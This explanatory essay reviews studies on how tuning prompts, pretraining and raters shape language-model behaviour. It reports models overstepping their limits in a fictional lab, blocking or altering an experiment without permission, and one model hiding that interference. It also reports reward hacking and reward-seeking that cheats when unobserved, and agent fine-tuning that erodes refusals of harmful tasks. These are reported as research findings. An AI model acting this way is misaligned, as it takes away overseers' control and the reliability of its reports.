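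The answers mattered even more. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped this step, misbehavior rose from about 1% to 19%, almost as high as with no added training. Skipping an earlier step, in which Claude improved the prompts, raised misbehavior only to 2%, a change within the margin of error.

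This also complicates the comparison between the two kinds of prompt. The researchers generated both sets of answers with added instructions, but they describe the final rewrite only for the advice data. Without the rewrite, the advice data did much worse than the test-like dilemmas with ethical reasoning (19% against 3%), though there was also much less of it. So the advantage of the advice data may come largely from its better-edited answers. Rewriting the answers to the test-like dilemmas in the same way, and using equal amounts of both kinds of data, would show how much the prompts contributed.

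These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, not preference comparisons. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. When they used the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF training to filter test-like transcripts, the result was worse than with their simple filter. They suspect that this model, like Claude itself, had not learned well how an agent should behave in such situations. Adding agentic prompts to a preference pool may therefore achieve little if the reward model has the same weakness.

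### Tools that the model never needs

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment on prompts. They started with reinforcement learning environments in which a user makes a harmful request or tries to get around the model's restrictions, usually with no system prompt or a short one. They made a second version of some environments, with more varied and complex system prompts and a list of tools the model could call. The users' messages stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering them.

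When the researchers added environments with tools and different system prompts to the simple ones, the model improved faster on the three agentic tests. The difference was small but significant, and it can't have come from new topics because the user's requests were the same. A model that sees harmful requests only in plain chat could learn to behave well everywhere or only in plain chat, and examples that include tools make the first more likely. But the system prompts and tools changed together, so either could have produced the gain.

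Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the original tests. But models still misbehave in newer tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put 12 models into a fictional AI laboratory where the model objected to an experiment. Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the work without permission in 8 of 20 runs and told the team each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid the interference in 11.

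With only 20 runs, Opus 4.5's true rate could be from 22% to 61%. The researchers were looking for failures and developed this scenario partly by trying it on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results don't fairly rank the models. But they still show that a perfect score on one set of agentic dilemmas doesn't guarantee good behavior in another.

### When the added prompts are all harmless agent tasks

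A skew toward agentic data can cause the opposite problem. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned chat models on demonstrations of harmless tasks, either navigating websites or writing and running code. It then gave the models harmful tasks of the same kind.

| Model and kind of task | Harmful tasks completed, before | After | Harmful tasks refused, before | After |
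|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 23.8% | 61.9% | 31.8% | 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 27.0% | 54.0% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 14.3% | 57.1% | 3.2% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 43.4% | 66.1% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 63.3% | 72.4% | 13.7% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 58.3% | 86.0% | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 30.1% | 42.0% | 40.1% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.2% | 77.8% | 19.9% | 3.2% |

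Every model completed more harmful tasks after the training, and refusals fell in six of the eight cases. Refusals rose for GLM and Qwen on web tasks, but from a very low level. The percentages are consistent with a test of 63 tasks, which would mean GLM went from two refusals to three and Qwen from two to eight.

Much of the increase in completed harmful tasks probably reflects greater skill. Llama also went from completing 2.4% of a separate set of harmless web tasks before the training to 22.4% afterward. If the harmful test had 63 tasks, Llama refused 20 and completed 15 before the training, then refused 5 and completed 39 afterward. It initially completed 35% of the 43 tasks it did not refuse. At that rate, it would have completed about 20 of the 58 it did not refuse after training. Fewer refusals would then account for about 5 of the 24 additional harmful tasks, and a higher success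 rate for the other 19.

The loss of refusals is still an effect of the training data. Developers usually collect agentic demonstrations under ordinary conditions, so the data contains no harmful requests, and a model can't learn from it which tasks to refuse. Adding harmful tasks paired with refusals would give the model those examples.

Hahm and colleagues tried a different remedy, which was to add a short opening to the start of the agent's responses. They had noticed that before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot," while after fine-tuning the model put a high probability on words that begin carrying out the task. They searched for openings that led the agent to refuse harmful tasks and still complete harmless ones. This greatly increased refusals with little loss of performance. But the method is applied while the model is in use, so it doesn't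 show how many harmful examples the training data would need.

### Does variety teach the right goal?

These results seem to support training on as many kinds of situations as possible, as does an older experiment with game-playing agents. Developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that more varied training can help agents distinguish the intended goal from such substitutes.

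But variety can't rule out every wrong goal. If the coin moves around, running to the right stops working, but "get the coin" and "do whatever earns reward" still lead to the same behavior. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls a model reward-seeking if it reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on that. This differs from reward hacking, since a reward-seeking model may decide not to cheat on a coding task because a grader would probably notice. It then behaves as the developer wanted, but it might cheat when it expects no one to check.

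Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training with the same total compute favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

In a simplified example, suppose each round of training multiplies the probability of a way of reasoning in proportion to the reward it earns. If attempts that reason about the grader succeed 55% of the time and other attempts 50%, the odds of such reasoning grow by a factor of 1.1 each round. Odds that start at 1 in 10,000 would take about 97 rounds to become even. In a single environment, the model would probably learn the task well before then, and reasoning about the grader would no longer give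 it an advantage. If the 97 rounds cover 97 different environments, the model practices each task only once, but reasoning about the grader is reinforced in every round, provided that it carries over fully from one environment to the next.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier blog post, presents a more detailed model of this kind. In that model, the less likely a model is to reason about reward at the start, the more environments it takes for that reasoning to become dominant. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the required number of environments by about the same factor. The result assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over at least as well as skill at particular tasks. The post acknowledges that other assumptions are unrealistic, such as that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help a model that reasons about reward.

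Variety also helps good strategies that work everywhere, such as trying to do what the user wants, compete with narrow habits. Which general strategy wins depends partly on how common each one is at the start. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait that appeared in none of the answers could not spread. The outcome also depends on whether the graders can be fooled. If they can, a model that thinks about the graders will score higher than one that does the task as intended, and adding environments with the same weakness will strengthen that advantage.

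The evidence that real models become reward-seeking is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. vigji (2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. Both studies compared models with different amounts of reinforcement learning. Testing the prediction about variety would require keeping the amount of training the same and changing the number of environments.

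There is also some evidence that good behavior can spread across different kinds of situations. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated OpenAI's experiment on beneficial traits with open models and their own training data. GPT-OSS-20B improved in domains left out of the training and on separate alignment tests. The other models they tried improved much less. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve.

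## How can the effect of the prompt mix be told apart from pretraining and raters?

To measure the effect of the prompt mix, researchers have to change the prompts while keeping the base model, the raters and the candidate answers the same. Few studies do this, because most preference datasets come with their own raters and answers. Experiments that change one factor at a time suggest that pretraining has a lasting influence on a model's values and reasoning habits. They don't show that the prompt mix is unimportant, because the size of each effect depends on which base models and prompt pools the researchers compare.

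### Why comparing two datasets isn't enough

Suppose a developer trains one base model on two preference datasets, and the second version refuses more often. If the causes simply add up, the difference in refusal rates is

(pool₂ − pool₁) + (raters₂ − raters₁) + (answers₂ − answers₁)

where each term is one ingredient's contribution. The developer sees only the total. An increase of 10 points could come entirely from the prompts, or the prompts could have lowered refusals by 5 points while the raters raised them by 15.

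Prompts and raters are especially hard to separate on an arena, because the person who writes a prompt also votes on the answers. A site that attracts more programmers gets more coding prompts and more votes from people who judge code as programmers do. PRISM's participants also rated answers to their own prompts. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that the model rated highest in the opening turn handled the rest of the conversation, so a participant's first rating also influenced the later answers, and probably the later prompts.

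Kirk and colleagues point out that if men ask about aliens more than women do, and GPT-4 answers questions on that topic poorly, men will rate GPT-4 lower even if men and women would judge any given answer identically. When they compared PRISM's ranking of models with the arena's, GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM and some open models did significantly better. They suggest that the prompts, the people or the incentives could explain the differences, but the comparison can't show which.

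Four kinds of comparison separate these causes to different degrees:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| A base model and its tuned version | Pretraining | Prompts, raters, answers and training method |
| One base model tuned on two datasets | Pretraining and training method | Prompts, raters and answers |
| The same prompts and answers with different raters | Everything except the raters | Nothing, but the result may hold only for that pool |
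| Every combination of base models, pools and raters | Everything except one ingredient at a time | Whatever differs within an ingredient, such as the topics and lengths of the prompts |

### Before and after tuning

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) studied why chatbots overuse words such as "delve." They started with the simplest comparison, giving Llama 3.2 3B Base and its Instruct version the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts to continue. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the Instruct version's.

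The lower figure amounts to one or two occurrences in 2.3 million words, so the 84-fold increase is very imprecise. But the Instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them significantly more often than the abstracts' human authors did. Preference training might be the cause, but Meta also put the Instruct version through supervised fine-tuning and safety training.

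Juzek and Ward therefore tested raters directly. They had the Instruct model write many versions of 50 abstracts and selected 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version that had many of the overused words and one that had few. They recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. Of the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions, 52.4% favored the version with more of the overused words.

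This result is weaker than the paper suggests. The main test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis accounts for this, but it tests whether the win rate differs from zero instead of from 50%. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, which puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. Versions containing "nuanced," the word with the largest increase, won 46.6% of the time.

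If the preference is real, preference training could easily amplify it. Under the standard formula, a 52.4% preference multiplies the odds of the favored text by 2.6 at β = 0.1 and by about 15,000 at β = 0.01. Juzek and Ward can't say whether the preference would come from the raters' age, location or dialect, or from hurriedly skimming unfamiliar text. All the prompts requested scientific abstracts, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of the prompt mix.

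### Removing the skew

Another approach is to remove a skew from the data and see whether the problem remains. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) did this for languages. The paper first found that, of GPT-4's relevant answers to malicious prompts, 25% to 38% were harmful in low-resource languages (those with little training text), compared with at most 2% in high-resource ones. GPT-4 was a finished model, so this gap could have come from any stage of training.

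They then translated Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data so that each language had the same prompts and an equal share of the data. They trained Llama 2 7B on it and tested the model in five high-resource languages, including English and Chinese, and five low-resource ones, including Hausa and Igbo. The table shows harmful answers as a percentage of all relevant answers.

| Training | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap |
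|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| SFT | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| SFT, then RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |
| More multilingual pretraining, then SFT | 55.0% | 68.2% | 13.2 |

SFT reduced harmful answers by 20.0 points in the high-resource languages and 9.8 in the low-resource ones. The languages had equal shares of the tuning data, so those shares can't explain the difference. The reward model also picked the better answer 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% in low-resource ones, no better than guessing. Shen and colleagues conclude that the problem probably originates in pretraining, where the model saw too little text in the low-resource languages.

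Their own test of this explanation gives it little support. They repeated SFT on a version of Llama 2 that had received further pretraining on multilingual text. Harmful answers fell by 2.4 points in both groups, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. The extra pretraining may have been too small to close the gap, but translation could also be the cause. The same software translated the training data, the test prompts and the answers, and it probably works less well in Hausa than in French. The rates for low-resource languages are also less certain because only 28% of the SFT model's answers in those languages were relevant.

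*All Languages Matter* (2023) found that Llama 2 Chat was less safe than Vicuna in English but safer in other languages, and attributed this to Llama 2 being a stronger base model than the original LLaMA behind Vicuna. But the two chat models also had very different tuning data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

Later experiments on other skills suggest that tuning data can help even where pretraining text is scarce. When Dhaliwal and colleagues tested models on mathematics and API calls, the models needed examples in Bengali and Swahili more often than in Spanish or Japanese. A language's share of the tuning data may therefore matter more when pretraining in that language is weak, at least for skills like these.

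### One base model, two datasets

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) kept the base model fixed and changed the dataset. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models either on English conversations from WildChat or on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. They then asked each model 550 questions adapted from PRISM and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

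Training on WildChat made the 3-billion-parameter Llama model 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration, while training on Alpaca made it 1 point more likely. Alpaca instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. Both versions started from the same base model, so pretraining can't explain the difference.

The prompts may not explain the difference either, because the models may have imitated the answers paired with them. Bhatia and colleagues found that 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples took a neutral stance and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples took a supportive one. They suggest that WildChat's answers are neutral because they came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If one model had written new answers to both sets of prompts, any remaining difference would have come from the prompts.

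Next, they gave the tuned models preference training on two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. They report minimal change in the models' stances. But in their UltraFeedback results, supportive answers about climate change rose by 20 points with PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, and by 27 points with SimPO, a relative of DPO. Most other shifts were smaller.

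Bhatia and colleagues suspected that preference training had little effect because the two answers in a pair rarely took different stances. They took 9,453 prompts from the same two datasets and had a Qwen model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each. They labeled the supportive answer as better in one version of the data and the opposing answer as better in the other.

Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO to prefer supportive answers raised its support for immigration by 53 points. With the labels reversed, the model moved only partway toward opposition. PPO changed support by at most 2 points in either direction. Both DPO runs used the same prompts and answers, so the labels caused the difference between their results. But the labels had such a large effect only because the answers disagreed sharply, so how much the answers differ limits how much raters can influence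 the model.

### The same prompts, different raters

In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found that human raters disagreed about the answers even within clusters of nearly identical prompts, such as one about God from seven religious and seven nonreligious participants. This suggests that differences in what people asked don't account for all of their disagreement.

The ranking of models also changed with the participants' region. Compared with their overall ranks, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, Llama 2 7B was seven lower among participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven higher among those from Africa. The researchers used a subset in which everyone had the same number of conversations of each type. That removes one difference between regions, but people could still choose different subjects within each type.

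Small samples are another problem. Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from 100 randomly drawn people were very noisy, and PRISM has only 60 participants from Asia. Rankings also depended on what people discussed. Zephyr 7B ranked high on controversial subjects and lower when people could ask anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

In a third analysis, Kirk and colleagues let different groups choose one model for everybody. When 100 American men chose, women and nonbinary people tended to get a model they liked less than when a representative group of 100 chose. The American sample's most popular model won only 45% of the time when people compared it with up to three others. So who rates the answers affects which model wins, but Kirk and colleagues compared finished models and didn't train any on the ratings.

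In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to the same gender-related prompts. Ratings of the same answer differed in 85.3% of cases. The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups.

Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points better than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better on toxicity than those trained on men's. However, each person rated only five of the 1,761 prompt–answer pairs, and each pair had about three raters. The men's and women's training data must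 therefore have differed in many of their prompts, even though both came from the same pool. Having both groups rate every pair would have removed this difference in prompts.

How researchers combine the ratings can matter as much as who gives them. Training on every rating, including those that disagreed with the majority, reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on only the majority's view.

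The instructions given to a rater also matter. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept the prompts fixed and changed only how the rater, Llama 3.1 70B, judged the answers. When it scored one answer at a time under simple instructions, the model trained on its scores rose from a starting average of 34.0 across five benchmarks to 43.5. When it compared answers in pairs under detailed guidelines, the average rose only to 40.3, so the change in instructions removed a third of the gain.

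### A worked crossing

To compare pretraining with the prompt mix, researchers can train every combination of base model and pool. Imagine that they tune base models A and B on pools P and Q, with the same raters and the same model writing the answers, and get these refusal rates:

| | Pool P | Pool Q | Effect of changing the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 12% | 20% | 8 points |
| Base model B | 15% | 31% | 16 points |
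| Effect of changing the base model | 3 points | 11 points | |

The average effect of the pool is 12 points, and the average effect of the base model is 7. But the pool's effect is twice as large on B as on A. Statisticians call this an interaction, and its size here is

(31 − 15) − (20 − 12) = 8 points

Because the pool and the base model interact, the pool's share of the increase in refusals depends on which is changed first. Going from A with P to B with Q raises the refusal rate by 19 percentage points. Changing the pool first adds 8 points, or 42% of the increase. If the base model is changed first, the pool adds 16 points, or 84%. The interaction also appears in the odds of refusal, which switching to Q multiplies by 1.8 on A and 2.5 on B, so it isn't an artifact of using percentages.

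A developer who tested both pools only on A would expect an 8-point increase on B, but the actual increase is twice that. Someone who compared only A with P and B with Q could not tell how much of the 19-point difference came from the prompt pool.

Interactions are also harder to measure than averages. If each of the four models answers its own 500 test prompts, the standard error is about 1.7 points for the pool's average effect and 3.5 for the interaction. Halving the interaction's standard error would take four times as many prompts. Each combination would also need several training runs.

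The number of runs grows quickly. Adding two groups of raters makes eight combinations, and adding two sets of answers makes 16. With three runs of each, the researchers would have to train 48 models.

It takes fewer resources to improve one ingredient after another, as He and colleagues did. Better scoring of answers raised the average across six benchmarks by 1.78 points, better choice of prompts by 1.07, and better choice of answer pairs by 2.46. But in a stepwise experiment, each gain can depend on which changes came before it, as the pool's share does above. He and colleagues also chose prompts by whether different models' answers got similar scores, not by topic. The 1.07 points therefore measure the effect of one way of selecting prompts, and are weak evidence about the effect of the mix of tasks or languages.

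### Swapping the base model

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, crossed pretrained models with supervised fine-tuning datasets. They studied 32 cognitive biases (systematic errors in judgment). To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model how much of something to allocate, with and without first mentioning 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, on a scale from −1 to 1.

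One study trained two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu 2 and Flan, repeating each combination three times with different random seeds. Each trained model received a list of 32 scores. The study then tested whether these lists were more alike among models that shared a base model or among models that shared instruction data.

One measure they used is the silhouette score. For each model, let *a* be its average distance from the others in its group and *b* its average distance from those in the other group. The score is

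(b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all models. It is 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014.

Pretraining therefore mattered more than the instruction data, but neither separated the models well. Models with the same base were on average 11% closer to one another than to models with the other base, compared with 4% for models with the same instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned on Tulu 2 or ShareGPT.

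The comparison also favored pretraining as the explanation in some ways. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining text, and the researchers chose them partly because their finished versions had shown opposite biases. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and may preserve more of the base model than full fine-tuning, though the Llama and Mistral results reduce this concern. The study used no preference comparisons, and both datasets were broad collections of instructions, so it didn't test a deliberately skewed prompt mix.

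In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test by having reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that a Gemma-based reward model preferred versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one preferred "Freedom," although one developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

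Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical settings and data. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. Switching datasets made little difference. More data narrowed the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mostly close it. A reward model based on Qwen still differed from both after that much training.

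The reward models started from chat versions of Llama and Gemma, so the difference could have come from Meta's and Google's tuning. But the pretrained versions showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words. One-word answers are an unusual test, and the researchers did not measure how the reward models would change a chat model's longer answers.

In the formula for the best policy, the base model can therefore affect the result through the starting probabilities π₀(y | x) and, if the reward model comes from the same family, through r(x, y). *RewardBench 2* (2025) found another sign of the effect on the reward model. Reward models slightly favored text from their own base model's family, even after accounting for the reward models' training data.

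A reward model's preferences can thus differ from those of its raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared each answer rewritten to exaggerate a feature with a second rewrite that removed it, so that the rewriting itself would not affect the result. The features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, so a developer could wrongly blame raters for a style they slightly disliked.

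### Is the prompt mix a minor cause?

These studies support a serious argument that the prompt mix matters less than pretraining or raters. In theory, under ideal conditions, the solution depends directly on the reference model and the raters' choices but not on each prompt's share of the data. In practice, Itzhak and colleagues found that models resembled those with the same base more than those with the same data, and Christian and colleagues found that changing the dataset hardly altered a reward model's values. Bhatia and colleagues caused a large shift in stance by reversing labels on fixed prompts. Movva and colleagues made a reward model far safer by reversing up to 1,000 arena votes without changing any prompts.

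The main weakness of this argument is that the ranking depends on what the researchers chose to compare. In the invented crossing, suppose Q had been only a quarter as different from P, and refusals had changed in proportion. The refusal rates with Q would be 14% on A and 19% on B. The pool's average effect would fall to 3 points and the base model's to 4, so pretraining would seem more important. Itzhak and colleagues compared two very different base models and two general-purpose datasets, so pretraining was likely to show the larger effect.

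The effect of the prompt mix also depends on the behavior being measured. It was large in two cases where the base model was held fixed. Adding other languages to English tuning data made Marchisio and colleagues' model answer in the user's language far more often, and raising the share of correct hints was enough to make Soubki and colleagues' model follow wrong ones. By contrast, few people would expect adding Korean prompts to change whether a model prefers love or freedom.

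Raters also can't influence a model on subjects that the prompts don't cover. Starling, for example, didn't adopt its reward model's preferences among countries, probably because its prompts didn't cover that subject. So a finding that raters matter more than prompts holds only for pools with prompts on which raters disagree.

Pretraining probably has more influence than the tuning data on a model's general values and reasoning biases. The evidence for an effect of the tuning data is much stronger for the language of the model's replies and for which harmless requests it refuses. A developer who already has a base model can also change the prompt pool far more cheaply than the pretraining.

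### What outsiders can test

Anyone with a few graphics processors can compare an open base model with its tuned version or train it on two public pools. Christian and colleagues released their code and reward models, and used base models with only 2 and 3 billion parameters. A university group could also train each of two open base models on each of two pools. It could, for example, repeat the Olmo 3 mixing experiments on a second open base model to see whether adding coding prompts has the same odd effect.

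Outsiders can also hire human raters, though they cost more. One group of paid raters could judge answers to both arena prompts and Anthropic's red-team prompts, and a second group could judge the same answers. This would separate the effect of the prompts from that of the raters, which isn't possible with the original datasets. The hired raters would still differ from arena visitors, who vote without pay on questions they chose themselves.

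Outsiders can rarely change pretraining, because training a large base model from scratch costs too much. They can swap one finished base model for another, but the two usually differ in size, architecture and pretraining text all at once. Fully open projects such as OLMo allow narrower tests because they publish their pretraining data and recipes.

Some questions can be answered only with a company's private records. Singh and colleagues could run their arena experiment because Cohere had the prompts that the site sent to Cohere's models. OpenAI could trace its models' habit of mentioning goblins because it had the rewards and the versions of the model saved during training. An outsider who sees only the finished model can measure how often it mentions goblins or refuses a harmless request, but can't rerun its training with a different pool of prompts.
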